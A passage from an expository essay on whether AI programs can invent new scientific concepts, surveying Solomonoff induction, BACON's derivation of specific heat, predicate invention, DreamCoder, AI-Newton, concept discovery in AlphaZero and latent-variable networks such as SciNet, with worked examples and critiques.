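K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs, x, y and z, applies x to z and y to z, and then applies the first result to the second. Together they can represent truth, though neither is defined in terms of it. Let K stand for "true" and S K for "false". S K x y becomes (K y)(x y), which becomes y, so "false" returns the second input, just as "true" returns the first. The expression "b x y" therefore means "if b is true, then x; otherwise y", so a language with no word for "if" can express a conditional.

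*The computational origin of representation* (Piantadosi, 2020) uses this approach to build lists, repetition and words like "all" and "some", and describes how a neural network could carry out the operations. If minds have operations this powerful, and if concepts are computations, then people can in principle express every concept. The second condition is open to dispute. Fodor thought that "dog" gets its meaning partly from a causal connection with dogs, which a program alone would lack. The condition is easier to accept for the predictions of a scientific theory, which scientists often compute.

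Real minds also have limited memory, which Rule and Piantadosi use to explain how people gain concepts. A mind that could combine at most five symbols at a time could not form a thought that needs six. If it named two groups of three symbols, it could express that thought with just the two names, and then use them to build larger groups. Fodor recognised that such limits exist but considered them theoretically uninteresting. For science they seem more important than the unlimited case, because every scientist has a limited memory.

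### A space that contains every computable theory

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a theory of prediction whose hypothesis space includes every theory that a computer could run. Each theory is a program that prints out a sequence of observations, written as 0s and 1s. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter theories count for more. The total support for a sequence of data x is

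M(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p))

where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x. To predict the next observation, one compares the support for x followed by 0 with the support for x followed by 1. Programs that have already made a wrong prediction drop out. Among those that remain, a 100-bit program counts 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much as one of 110 bits. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend the approach and argue that it resolves several old puzzles about how evidence supports a theory.

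The hypothesis space of such a system contains programs for Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity from the beginning, along with programs for computable theories that nobody has thought of. When observations contradict Newton's program, the system shifts weight to other programs, whatever terms people would use to describe them. Its concepts can therefore change while its hypothesis space and objective stay fixed, so premise 3 is false as a general claim of logic.

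This also weakens Battleday and Gershman's reply to Simon that someone has to supply the problem and its basic terms. A single hypothesis space works for every subject. But people must still decide which observations the system should predict, and that decision was an important part of Lavoisier's work.

The choice of programming language also affects which theories count as simple. General relativity would take fewer bits in a language with a built-in command for curved space. Switching between two universal languages changes the length of the shortest program for any theory by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference stops mattering with enough data, but it can determine which theory is favored when there is little. A difference of 50 bits changes a theory's weight by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Adding a new scientific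 term is a small change of the same kind, since it shortens the theories that use the term.

### Expressible but hard to find

Solomonoff's sum includes every theory, and nobody can search them all. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible strings of 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters of ordinary text. A computer that tested a billion strings a second would need 40 trillion years to test them all, almost 3,000 times the age of the universe. Some programs also run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no general method can identify all of them. So no computer, however fast, can calculate Solomonoff's sum exactly.

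We can therefore infer very little about whether a system will find a theory from its ability to express it. The philosopher Michael Deigan has argued that a learner who generates hypotheses at random can't reliably consider a particular one until she has come across it and given it a label. Similarly, a language model can in principle output Einstein's 1905 papers but may never do so. But blind search is a poor model of research, because people have the same enormous number of possible theories to choose from and sometimes find good ones.

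New terms make the search easier. Suppose a theory uses a 20-bit expression four times, which takes 80 bits. If earlier work has given the expression a 5-bit name, the total falls to 20 bits. A search that tries short theories before long ones will then reach this theory after about 2⁶⁰, or 10¹⁸, times fewer attempts. A program can also get this benefit by introducing terms itself, which researchers call predicate invention. Someone or something still has to pick expressions worth naming, because each new name increases the number of combinations to try.

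### What the concept of mass saves

Even when a new term expresses nothing that the old vocabulary couldn't, it can reduce the description length, which is the combined length in bits of a theory and the data it accounts for. Suppose several carts collide in pairs on a smooth, level track. For any given pair, the changes in speed always have the same ratio, however fast the carts were going. For example, cart B's speed might always change three times as much as cart A's.

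Without the concept of mass, one can record the ratio of the changes in speed for every pair of carts. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n carts, so at 10 bits per ratio, enough to distinguish 1,024 values, the record takes 5n(n − 1) bits. With the concept of mass, one records a 10-bit number for each cart, plus the rule that changes in speed are inversely proportional to mass. If the rule takes 50 bits, the total is 10n + 50 bits.

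| Carts | Pairs | Cost of storing every ratio (bits) | Cost with mass (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 70 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 80 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 45 | 450 | 150 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,900 | 250 |

The two methods are equally efficient for five carts. For 20, using mass saves 87 per cent. Mass also lets an experimenter predict collisions that nobody has seen. If she adds a twenty-first cart, she can collide it with one of the others, work out its mass and predict its ratio with the other 19. With only a list of ratios, she would have to run all 20 collisions.

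Mass can be defined here in the old vocabulary, by choosing a standard cart and defining the mass of any other by the ratio of their speed changes in a collision. One could therefore fairly object that the saving comes from a pattern in the ratios, not from the word "mass". If B's speed changes by 3 for every 1 of A's, and C's by 2 for every 1 of B's, then C's must change by 6 for every 1 of A's. Without this pattern, giving each cart a mass would produce false predictions. But a system that uses the pattern by storing one number per cart has acquired something that functions as mass in these collisions, whether or not it has a name for it.

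### When there are too few data

With only two or three carts, mass makes the description longer. A system that only minimised description length would therefore keep the list of ratios, even though mass would give it better predictions about the next cart. The number of carts needed before mass shortens the description also depends on how many bits the rule takes in the chosen language. If the rule took 200 bits instead of 50, mass would shorten the description only when there were more than eight carts.

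Mercury's orbit shows how serious this can be. Einstein explained a slow extra rotation of the orbit, about 43 seconds of arc per century, that Newton's theory left unexplained. Writing that number to the nearest second takes 6 bits. General relativity would almost certainly take more than 6 bits beyond what Newton's theory needs, so if the orbit had been the only evidence, Newton's theory with a correction for Mercury would have been the shorter description. The AI researcher Tom Zahavy has also objected to treating discovery as compression.

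A broader measure might have favoured Einstein's theory earlier. He was looking for a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and explained why all bodies fall at the same rate, and a description of physics as a whole would have to include a penalty for leaving those problems unsolved. Nobody knows how to calculate that penalty in bits. Eddington's eclipse measurements, and the other observations that made general relativity hard to do without, came after Einstein had found the theory.

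## Programs that introduce new terms by explicit rules

Since the 1970s, researchers have written narrow programs that introduce new terms by following explicit rules. Anyone can read the rules, so we can list what each program started with and what it added.

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, one of the first of these programs, to explore elementary mathematics. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) reports that AM started with about 100 concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and made new ones by generalising, specialising and combining them. It reached multiplication, prime numbers and the theorem that every whole number above one has a unique prime factorisation. But AM had no measurements to explain, so programs that work from data are a better test of the argument about science.

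### BACON and specific heat

BACON is a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed from the late 1970s to find laws in tables of measurements. Two of its rules define new terms. If two quantities rise together, BACON defines their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it defines their product. A third rule proposes a law when a quantity stays nearly constant. BACON treats defined terms like measured quantities, so it can combine them again.

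These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law. In the table, D is a planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and P is the length of its year in Earth years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance D and period P rise together, so BACON defines the ratio D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON defines their product, D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant. The new terms here are only abbreviations for arithmetic on the two measured quantities.

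The version called BACON.4 can also introduce a quantity that nobody measured. When a law changes with something that has a name but no number, such as the substance in a container, BACON.4 gives each named thing a number, called an intrinsic property. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) uses batteries as an example. With one battery in a circuit, the current multiplied by the resistance is constant (the paper gives the ratio, but it should be the product). Another battery gives a different constant, so BACON assigns each battery a number, which physicists would call its voltage.

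Langley and Zytkow work through a harder case, the law that Joseph Black found around 1760 for the final temperature T_f of two substances in contact:

T_f = (c₁M₁T₁ + c₂M₂T₂)/(c₁M₁ + c₂M₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the masses, T₁ and T₂ are the starting temperatures, and c₁ and c₂ are the specific heats, which measure how much heat it takes to warm a given mass of each substance. The programmers gave BACON.4 the masses, the starting temperatures and the names of the substances, but not the specific heats. The program could obtain the final temperature for any combination of these inputs.

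BACON.4 started with water in both containers. It varied T₂ and found that T_f changed linearly with it. It then varied T₁, M₂ and M₁ in turn, each time looking for laws in the slopes and intercepts from the previous round. After four rounds it had the law for water, in which the specific heats cancel out. When it replaced the water in the second container with mercury and then with ethyl alcohol, three constants in its law changed. BACON.4 could not use a substance's name in a ratio or a product, so it applied its rule for intrinsic properties and gave each substance a number based on one of the three constants.

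Langley and Zytkow point out that the number was bound to match the constant it came from. But it was also linearly related to the other two constants, which was a real finding because it could have been false. BACON.4 then varied the first substance too and found that the same numbers still worked, so it used them for both containers.

The resulting specific heats are 1 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol. If a kilogram of water at 20 °C is put in contact with a kilogram of mercury at 60 °C, the law gives a final temperature of 21.3 °C. With alcohol in place of mercury, it gives 32.5 °C. Anyone who had measured only these two results could work out both specific heats and predict that a kilogram of alcohol at 20 °C and a kilogram of mercury at 60 °C would settle at 22.7 °C.

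Specific heat is a latent variable, a quantity absent from the data that a model introduces to account for them. BACON.4 therefore did more than abbreviate its measurements. However, Bradshaw and colleagues note that its derivation of Black's law, published in 1980, was incomplete and that its successor's was correct. The successor, described in *BACON.5*, also used a simple kind of analogy to find symmetrical laws more quickly.

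BACON.4 could not find the range over which a law holds. A later program, FAHRENHEIT, could do so by defining two more terms for each law, its upper and lower limits. With 0.1 kg of water at 30 °C and 5 kg of mercury, it found that Black's law held only if the mercury started between −18 and 142 °C. At those limits the final temperature would be 0 or 100 °C, where water freezes or boils. FAHRENHEIT gave the correct numerical limits but had no concept of freezing or boiling to explain them.

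### Inventing "parent"

Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning in which programs learn if–then rules, called clauses, from facts and examples. The terms in these clauses are called predicates, hence the name predicate invention. If B is the background knowledge, E⁺ and E⁻ are the positive and negative examples, and ps(X) is the set of predicates in X, then a learned theory H contains an invented predicate when

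ps(H) ∖ ps(B ∪ E⁺ ∪ E⁻) ≠ ∅

In other words, H uses at least one term that appears in neither the background knowledge nor the examples.

Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, illustrate this with a family. A program knows who is whose mother or father, and has to learn what "grandparent" means from examples. Using only the given terms, it needs four clauses, where ← means "if":

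- grandparent(X,Z) ← mother(X,Y), mother(Y,Z)
- grandparent(X,Z) ← father(X,Y), mother(Y,Z)
- grandparent(X,Z) ← mother(X,Y), father(Y,Z)
- grandparent(X,Z) ← father(X,Y), father(Y,Z)

With an invented predicate, "inv", three are enough:

- grandparent(X,Z) ← inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z)
- inv(X,Y) ← mother(X,Y)
- inv(X,Y) ← father(X,Y)

A person reading these clauses can see that "inv" means "parent". The reduction in clauses grows with each generation, because every link in the chain could be a mother or a father. Without "parent", defining an ancestor n generations back takes 2ⁿ clauses. The table also lists the number of literals, which are the separate statements within the clauses. The columns for "parent" include the two clauses that define it.

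| Relation | Clauses without "parent" | Literals without "parent" | Clauses with "parent" | Literals with "parent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 4 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 32 | 3 | 8 |
| Great-great-grandparent | 16 | 80 | 3 | 9 |

This comparison defines each relation from scratch. If a program has already learned "grandparent", it can define a great-grandparent as the mother or father of a grandparent, which takes two more clauses, or one if it has invented the term "parent". Both relations together then take six clauses without the invented term and four with it. Much of the saving in the table therefore comes from reusing earlier terms, whether or not the program invented them.

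The method goes back to Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine's work in 1988. Resolution is a rule of logic that combines two clauses by cancelling a statement that one of them establishes and the other requires. Muggleton and Buntine ran it in reverse. Take the first two of the four clauses above, which differ only in whether X is Y's mother or father. The reversed rule looks for a single clause from which both could have come:

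grandparent(X,Z) ← inv(X,Y), mother(Y,Z)

It also adds the two clauses that define "inv". Treating the other pair the same way and merging the results leaves the three-clause version. Muggleton and Buntine's program, CIGOL, prompted a user to approve and name its new terms. Cropper and Morel say nobody showed that such methods could always find a solution when one existed.

Progress was slow after that. *Turning 30* (2020) explains that researchers did not know how many arguments a new predicate should have, or what order to put them in. "Parent" has two, a parent and a child. Popular programs such as FOIL, Progol and ALEPH did not invent predicates, according to *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019).

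Interest revived with Metagol, a program that builds clauses from templates. One template is P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B), where P, Q and R can stand for given or invented predicates. In an example from *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), Metagol learns "grandparent" and introduces a symbol that corresponds to "parent". But people supply the templates, and without suitable ones Metagol cannot learn any solution. The program in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) also found "parent", but the task already included an empty auxiliary relation, so the program only had to define the new term, not determine that one was needed.

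Cropper and Morel removed the need for templates. Their program, POPPI, proposes a set of clauses, tests it on the examples and uses each failure to rule out other sets that must also fail. It works out the number and types of an invented predicate's arguments itself, but people still limit the size of the answer. In two of the experiments the limit was three clauses, which would have excluded the four-clause definition of "grandparent". A program can therefore need an invented term to stay within the limit, even when the term is logically unnecessary.

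In one of these experiments, the task was to learn to move a simulated robot 16 squares to the right, using only a predicate for moving one square. A single clause for this needs 17 literals. POPPI could invent a predicate for moving four squares and use it four times, which takes 10 literals in total. It learned much faster than the same program without predicate invention. On other puzzles, where new terms didn't help, the larger search usually slowed it down. Learning to find a duplicate in a list took 91 seconds instead of 48. POPPI also wasted time on sets of clauses that differed in form but meant the same thing.

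Predicate invention is still not a standard feature of these programs. The program in *ANDRE* (2026), which combines logic with neural-network methods, learns the four clauses of the grandparent task without inventing "parent". Its designers gave it a fixed list of statements about mothers and fathers to choose from.

### Building a library

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2020, extends this approach from logical clauses to computer programs in general. In each cycle, it first tries to write a short program for each of a set of tasks, using a neural network to suggest operations. It then rewrites the successful programs to find shared parts, and adds a part to its library if doing so reduces the total description length of the library and programs. Finally, it retrains the network on the tasks it has solved and on new tasks it creates by running random programs.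 In the next cycle, each library entry counts as a single operation, so DreamCoder can find programs that were previously too long to find.

In one experiment, the tasks were 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from study sheets for physics exams. DreamCoder received numerical examples of each law and started with only arithmetic and general operations on lists. After eight cycles it had solved 93 per cent of the tasks. Along the way it had added several operations on vectors to its library, including one for a vector's length. It had also formed a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force:

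F = Gm₁m₂/r² and F = kq₁q₂/r²

Here m is mass, q is electric charge, r is the distance between the objects, and G and k are constants. DreamCoder identified what the two laws have in common, but the masses and charges were already in its data. Its new terms were mathematical, whereas BACON.4 introduced a physical quantity missing from the measurements.

### AI-Newton

In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) pursued the broader goal of having a program work through many experiments in mechanics and build its own concepts, without supervision or prior knowledge of physics. They gave it 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and sloping surfaces, and added random errors to the data. They told the program which objects each experiment contained and how they were arranged. It could measure positions, distances, spring lengths and time, and it could add, subtract, multiply, divide,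 raise to a power and calculate rates of change.

AI-Newton repeatedly chooses an experiment and a few concepts, then looks for a combination of those concepts that stays constant or equals zero. A constant combination may become a new concept. If a law also holds in several other experiments, AI-Newton proposes it as a general law.

AI-Newton's first concepts are simple ones, such as velocity, the rate at which position changes. It defined a ball's mass by hanging the ball from a standard spring and measuring how far the spring stretched. In some runs it instead defined mass by how fast a ball oscillated on a spring. Physicists call the first quantity gravitational mass and the second inertial mass. AI-Newton found that the two agreed and kept only one. This agreement was an important clue for Einstein, but here it followed from the Newtonian equations used to generate the data.

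AI-Newton's route to energy shows how one concept can lead to another. In collisions between elastic balls, AI-Newton finds that the total of mv² stays constant, where m is mass and v is speed. When a ball is attached to a spring, mv² is no longer constant, so AI-Newton looks for a simple term to add that makes the total constant again. Suppose a 1 kg ball oscillates on a spring with stiffness k = 100 newtons per metre and passes the centre at 1 metre per second. At the centre, mv² is 1 joule. When the ball is x = 5 cm away, mv² has fallen to 0.75, but kx² has risen from 0 to 0.25, so the sum is unchanged. The new term, kx², is the spring's potential energy. AI-Newton's values are twice those in textbooks, which include a factor of ½ in both terms.

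Fang and colleagues report that AI-Newton, in tests limited to 1,200 attempts, found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law, his law of gravitation and the conservation of energy.

The claim that AI-Newton had no prior knowledge of physics is too strong. The program started with the mathematics of rates of change, which Newton had to develop himself. It also had ready-made categories for concepts that belong to a single object, such as mass, and for universal constants. The only forces in the simulations were gravity and spring forces. They left out friction, which made it harder for people to see that a moving object keeps moving unless a force acts on it. Fang and colleagues accept that inertia, like the principles of quantum mechanics, is hard to express purely in mathematics, and suggest that adding natural language might help.

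### The objection from hindsight

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected to programs like BACON. As Battleday and Gershman summarise the objection, the programmers already know the discovery, include only the relevant data and supply the basic terms that the final theory needs, so the program never has to work out what those terms should be. Lenat reached a similar conclusion about his own program AM, writing with John Seely Brown in 1984 that it had done well largely because its programming language, Lisp, was already close to mathematics, so small changes to the code often produced something meaningful.

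STAHLp, the program that "discovered" oxygen, is a good test of the objection. With M for mercury, CM for its calx, Ph for phlogiston and O for the colourless gas, its two starting beliefs are

M = CM + Ph and CM = M + O

Replacing M in the second belief with CM + Ph gives CM = CM + Ph + O. Cancelling CM leaves nothing on the left and Ph + O on the right. The program considers four repairs: add both substances to the left, remove both from the right, or add either one to the left and remove the other from the right. It then traces the fault back to its starting beliefs and makes the change that affects the fewest other beliefs, revising the first belief to M + O = CM + Ph.

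STAHLp did not introduce a term for oxygen, because the gas was already a named ingredient in the input. It changed a belief about which substances combine. In Thagard's scheme, this is a change to parts, which is a much smaller change than Lavoisier's reorganisation.

Battleday and Gershman show that STAHLp's input left out much of what chemists believed and had observed. Chemists before Lavoisier explained substances as mixtures of principles such as earth, water and fire, so a new substance had to fit into that scheme. They also had inconclusive and even negative evidence about whether metals other than lead gained weight when heated. Some thought that a diamond could vanish. For them, an equation with something on one side and nothing on the other was not necessarily a contradiction. If STAHLp had been given that belief, such an equation would not have triggered any revision.

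Lavoisier therefore had to change both the experiments and the terms before such equations could be useful. Chemists routinely weighed solids and liquids but not the surrounding air, so the total weights before and after a reaction rarely matched. Lavoisier included the air and used its density to convert changes in volume into changes in weight. He also found that mercury calx gave off a different gas when heated with charcoal than when heated alone. Eventually he replaced the short list of principles with an open-ended list of simple substances, each of which could be solid, liquid or gas. STAHLp carried out a small step that was possible only after most of this work.

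Simon and Langley had offered a partial reply before the objection appeared. In 1983, they and Gary Bradshaw wrote that they used history to identify what scientists already knew and how they thought about the problem, to test whether simple search could get from there to the discovery. They had developed early versions of BACON mainly on the laws of Kepler, Ohm and Snell, and the same few rules then worked on Black's data, although they had not designed the program for his law. They did not claim that BACON covered all of science, since scientists must also collect data and invent instruments.

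This reply works fairly well for specific heat. Black used measurements that were already 25 to 35 years old. His predecessors could weigh substances, measure temperatures and tell mercury from water, so BACON.4's input used only terms they already had. But the input was much neater than the data of 1760, and the programmers had decided which quantities mattered. The reply works poorly for oxygen, because STAHLp's input relied on Lavoisier's own idea that gases can be ingredients.

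Bradshaw and colleagues also provide evidence for the objection. They describe how a program could start from the ideas that heat is a quantity, that the total stays the same when objects touch, and that temperature is heat divided by an object's capacity for it. Such a program would need almost no search to find the law. They remark that the law then looks so obvious that it is hard to see why able scientists struggled to find it. Black blamed earlier confusion on a failure to distinguish the quantity of heat from its intensity. Making that distinction may have been the hardest part of his discovery, and BACON.4 did not make it.

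Supporters of BACON saw it as evidence about creativity in general. Thagard reviewed a 1987 book about the program in *Computerized Creativity* and thought it showed that there was nothing mysterious about creativity. He was responding to the common objection that a computer might play chess but would never discover relativity. *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery* (2010) credits such programs with undermining the belief that discovery needs a "divine spark". These programs are good evidence that some steps in a discovery are ordinary search. But rediscovering Kepler's law or specific heat doesn't show that a program could have chosen the measurements and terms that relativity started from.

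### Which concepts were new

The table separates what people gave each program from what it added.

| Program and case | Supplied | New |
|---|---|---|
| BACON.4, specific heat | Mass, temperature, names of substances; rules for ratios, products and intrinsic properties | Specific heat |
| STAHLp, oxygen | All the substances, including the gas; a test for unbalanced equations | No term; a revised belief about which substances combine |
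| Metagol, family | "Mother" and "father"; templates for clauses | "Parent" |
| DreamCoder, physics | The quantities in each law; arithmetic and operations on lists | Vector operations; a pattern for inverse-square laws |
| AI-Newton, mechanics | Objects, positions, lengths, time; rates of change; categories of concept | Velocity, mass, energy and others |

All of these programs except STAHLp added concepts, which is grade 5 on the shortened version of Thagard's list, and they did so with a fixed objective and a fixed language for their answers. Premise 3 is therefore false if a "change of concepts" includes adding a useful new term. The programs are less impressive because they were rediscovering known ideas, but they still contradict the premise that such systems cannot make the change at all.

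None of the programs reached grades 6 to 8, which involve reclassifying existing things as different kinds. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) writes that no one has yet solved the general problem of how a machine can change its own language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

BACON.4 can give "alcohol" a number, but it has no rule for deciding that the label covers two different substances. If the label did cover two, the number would change from one bottle to the next, and BACON.4 would find no single value that worked. ABACUS, a program from 1986, came closer to reclassifying things. Langley and Zytkow explain that it grouped data by the laws they obeyed, then looked for conditions that distinguished the groups. A chemist might use such groups to argue for two kinds of alcohol, but ABACUS could use them only to determine where each law applied.

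## Neural networks that learn concepts while their outputs stay fixed

BACON and AI-Newton built new terms by following rules that anyone can read. A neural network instead passes an input through layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts these calculations until the outputs score well, which also determines what the numbers inside the network, called activations, represent. If useful new concepts appear among the activations, then the network's concepts can change even though its set of possible outputs is fixed. Finding out what the activations represent is hard because they have no labels.

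### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

The argument uses chess as its example of a task without conceptual change. AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A search program uses these to look ahead. The network trains only on games that AlphaZero plays against itself, not on human games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network with linear probes. A probe is a simple formula that tries to calculate a concept from one layer's activations, z:

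g(z) = w·z + b

The researchers chose the weights w and the constant b to bring g(z) as close as possible to the concept's true value in up to 100,000 positions, then scored the formula on 30,000 others. They left the network unchanged. Because the formula is so simple, a high score means that the network has already performed most of the computation needed for the concept.

The team defined 116 of the concepts, such as having both bishops, and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). Many probes scored poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network but well on the trained one, so the network must have learned these concepts. They typically emerged after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

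AlphaZero also learned what the pieces are worth, whereas Shannon had to write such values into his formula by hand. McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result using only the piece counts. The weights in their prediction approached the piece values in chess books after about 128,000 training steps.

But the variety of AlphaZero's opening moves shrank during training, while in human play it grew over time. AlphaZero at first gave the 20 possible opening moves nearly equal chances, and by the end of training its play was about as varied as a choice among seven equally likely moves. Recorded human play went from the equivalent of little more than one move before 1800 to almost four by the end of the twentieth century.

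Probes can only find concepts that people have already defined, and finding a concept in a network does not show that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of what they found in AlphaZero's later layers. Their probes predicted Stockfish's measure of threats more accurately as training began to improve the network, then less accurately as it became stronger still. AlphaZero may have replaced the human concept with a better one, but a probe for the human concept could not identify the replacement.

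### Concepts absent from human games

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts they had not defined in advance. They treated a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another, and represented it as a vector v of weights on the activations in one layer.

They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each, they compared the line of play that the search had chosen with lines it had rejected, and looked for a vector satisfying

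v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) on the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) would pass, since 5 is more than 3, but (0, 0, 1) would fail. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that passed, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. (A vector of zeros also passes, so a real search has to exclude it.)

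Most of the vectors were of no use, so the team applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught. To test this, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The team fed AlphaZero 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations from its own games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The team kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reproduced its vector more accurately than those from the human games, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of candidates passed both filters. This test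 can show that a pattern is unusual in human games, but not that the idea is unknown to strong players, who may rarely have a chance to use it.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
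|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Given these counts, it should be at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation, so the gain is less certain than it appears.

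The study also lacked a control group of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. They call the result a proof of concept.

One of the concepts shows how hard it is to say what the players learned. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on a good square at once. AlphaZero first put it on a different square, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a poor exchange. In a second puzzle, White advances a pawn that shelters its own king. Schut and colleagues used the same vector to select both positions, but they admit that it is not immediately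 clear what the positions have in common. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tests whether such vectors affect AlphaZero's play. When the researchers shifted the activations along vectors for known strategic themes, the network solved more puzzles on those themes. This goes further than McGrath and colleagues' probes, though the themes came from people.

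If the new concepts are real, they are grade 5 changes, like the terms that BACON.4 and AI-Newton added. AlphaZero found them while its legal moves and goal stayed the same. The contrast between chess and science therefore rests partly on confusing the fixed terms in the rules with the changing terms a player uses to think about a position.

### Forcing a network to find hidden variables

In physics, researchers have encouraged networks to form concepts by giving them a narrow middle layer. The network's encoder turns observations into a few numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into predictions. If two numbers are enough to predict a hundred observations, they must capture something important about the system. These numbers are latent variables, like the specific heats that BACON.4 introduced, but nobody gives the network a rule for defining them.

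SciNet, a network designed by Raban Iten and colleagues, works this way. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (Li, Gu and Wu, 2024) describes one of its tests and extends it. The network receives the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, measured against the stars, and has to predict how they will change. Those directions change unevenly. If both planets moved in circles, Mars would appear to move forward by about 5 degrees a week when it is beyond the Sun and backward by about 2.5 degrees a week when it is closest to the Earth. Seen from the Sun, each planet would advance steadily, the Earth by 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by 3.7.

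Iten and colleagues assumed that the hidden variables change at constant rates. Li, Gu and Wu dropped that assumption and let a second network learn the rule of change, f, in

dh/dt = f(h)

where h is the list of hidden variables. They trained the whole system to reduce its prediction error plus a penalty that encourages the variables to be independent of each other. Their data were 3,665 weekly observations, simulated to cover Copernicus's lifetime. From a single week's pair of angles, the network had to predict the pairs over a 50-week sequence.

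Two hidden variables were enough, since the predictions were much worse with one and only slightly better with three or four. Both variables were linear combinations of the planets' angles around the Sun (a sum or difference would be one example), and under the learned rule each changed at a constant rate.

The network learned variables that change steadily. The narrow layer did not force this result, because the two angles seen from the Earth would also have fitted through it, but they would have needed a more complicated rule of change. Li, Gu and Wu therefore obtained as a result the steady change that SciNet's designers had assumed.

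But the steady motion was already in the simulation, which put both planets on circular orbits at constant speed. The real Mars follows an ellipse, and its direction from the Sun changes about 45 per cent faster when it is closest to the Sun than when it is farthest away. People also chose to track the Sun and Mars, to measure angles against the stars, and to describe change with a differential equation. They then recognised the hidden variables by comparing them with angles they already knew how to calculate.

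The network found quantities that change steadily, but it did not discover that the Earth goes round the Sun or reclassify the Earth as Copernicus did. The input included the Sun's direction from the Earth, which determines the Earth's direction from the Sun, so one of the two angles was effectively already there. The other, Mars's angle around the Sun, is just as useful in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's system, where the Sun circles the Earth and Mars circles the Sun. Even a simplified Ptolemaic model could use the same two angles, one for each of the circles that carry Mars.

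In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues removed another human choice by starting from video instead of measured angles. Their network predicted future frames through a narrow layer, and they estimated how many variables it needed. The estimate for a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, was about 4.7. Physicists use four: the angle of each arm and how fast each angle changes. Two of the network's variables roughly matched the angles, but the researchers could not match the others to any quantity they tried. They also applied the method to flames and a lava lamp, which have no standard short list of variables.

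### Predicting orbits without finding force

A network can also predict well without forming the concept that physicists would expect. Kepler used the shapes of planets' orbits to predict where the planets would be. Newton explained those shapes with a force that also accounts for falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind language models, would get from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's.

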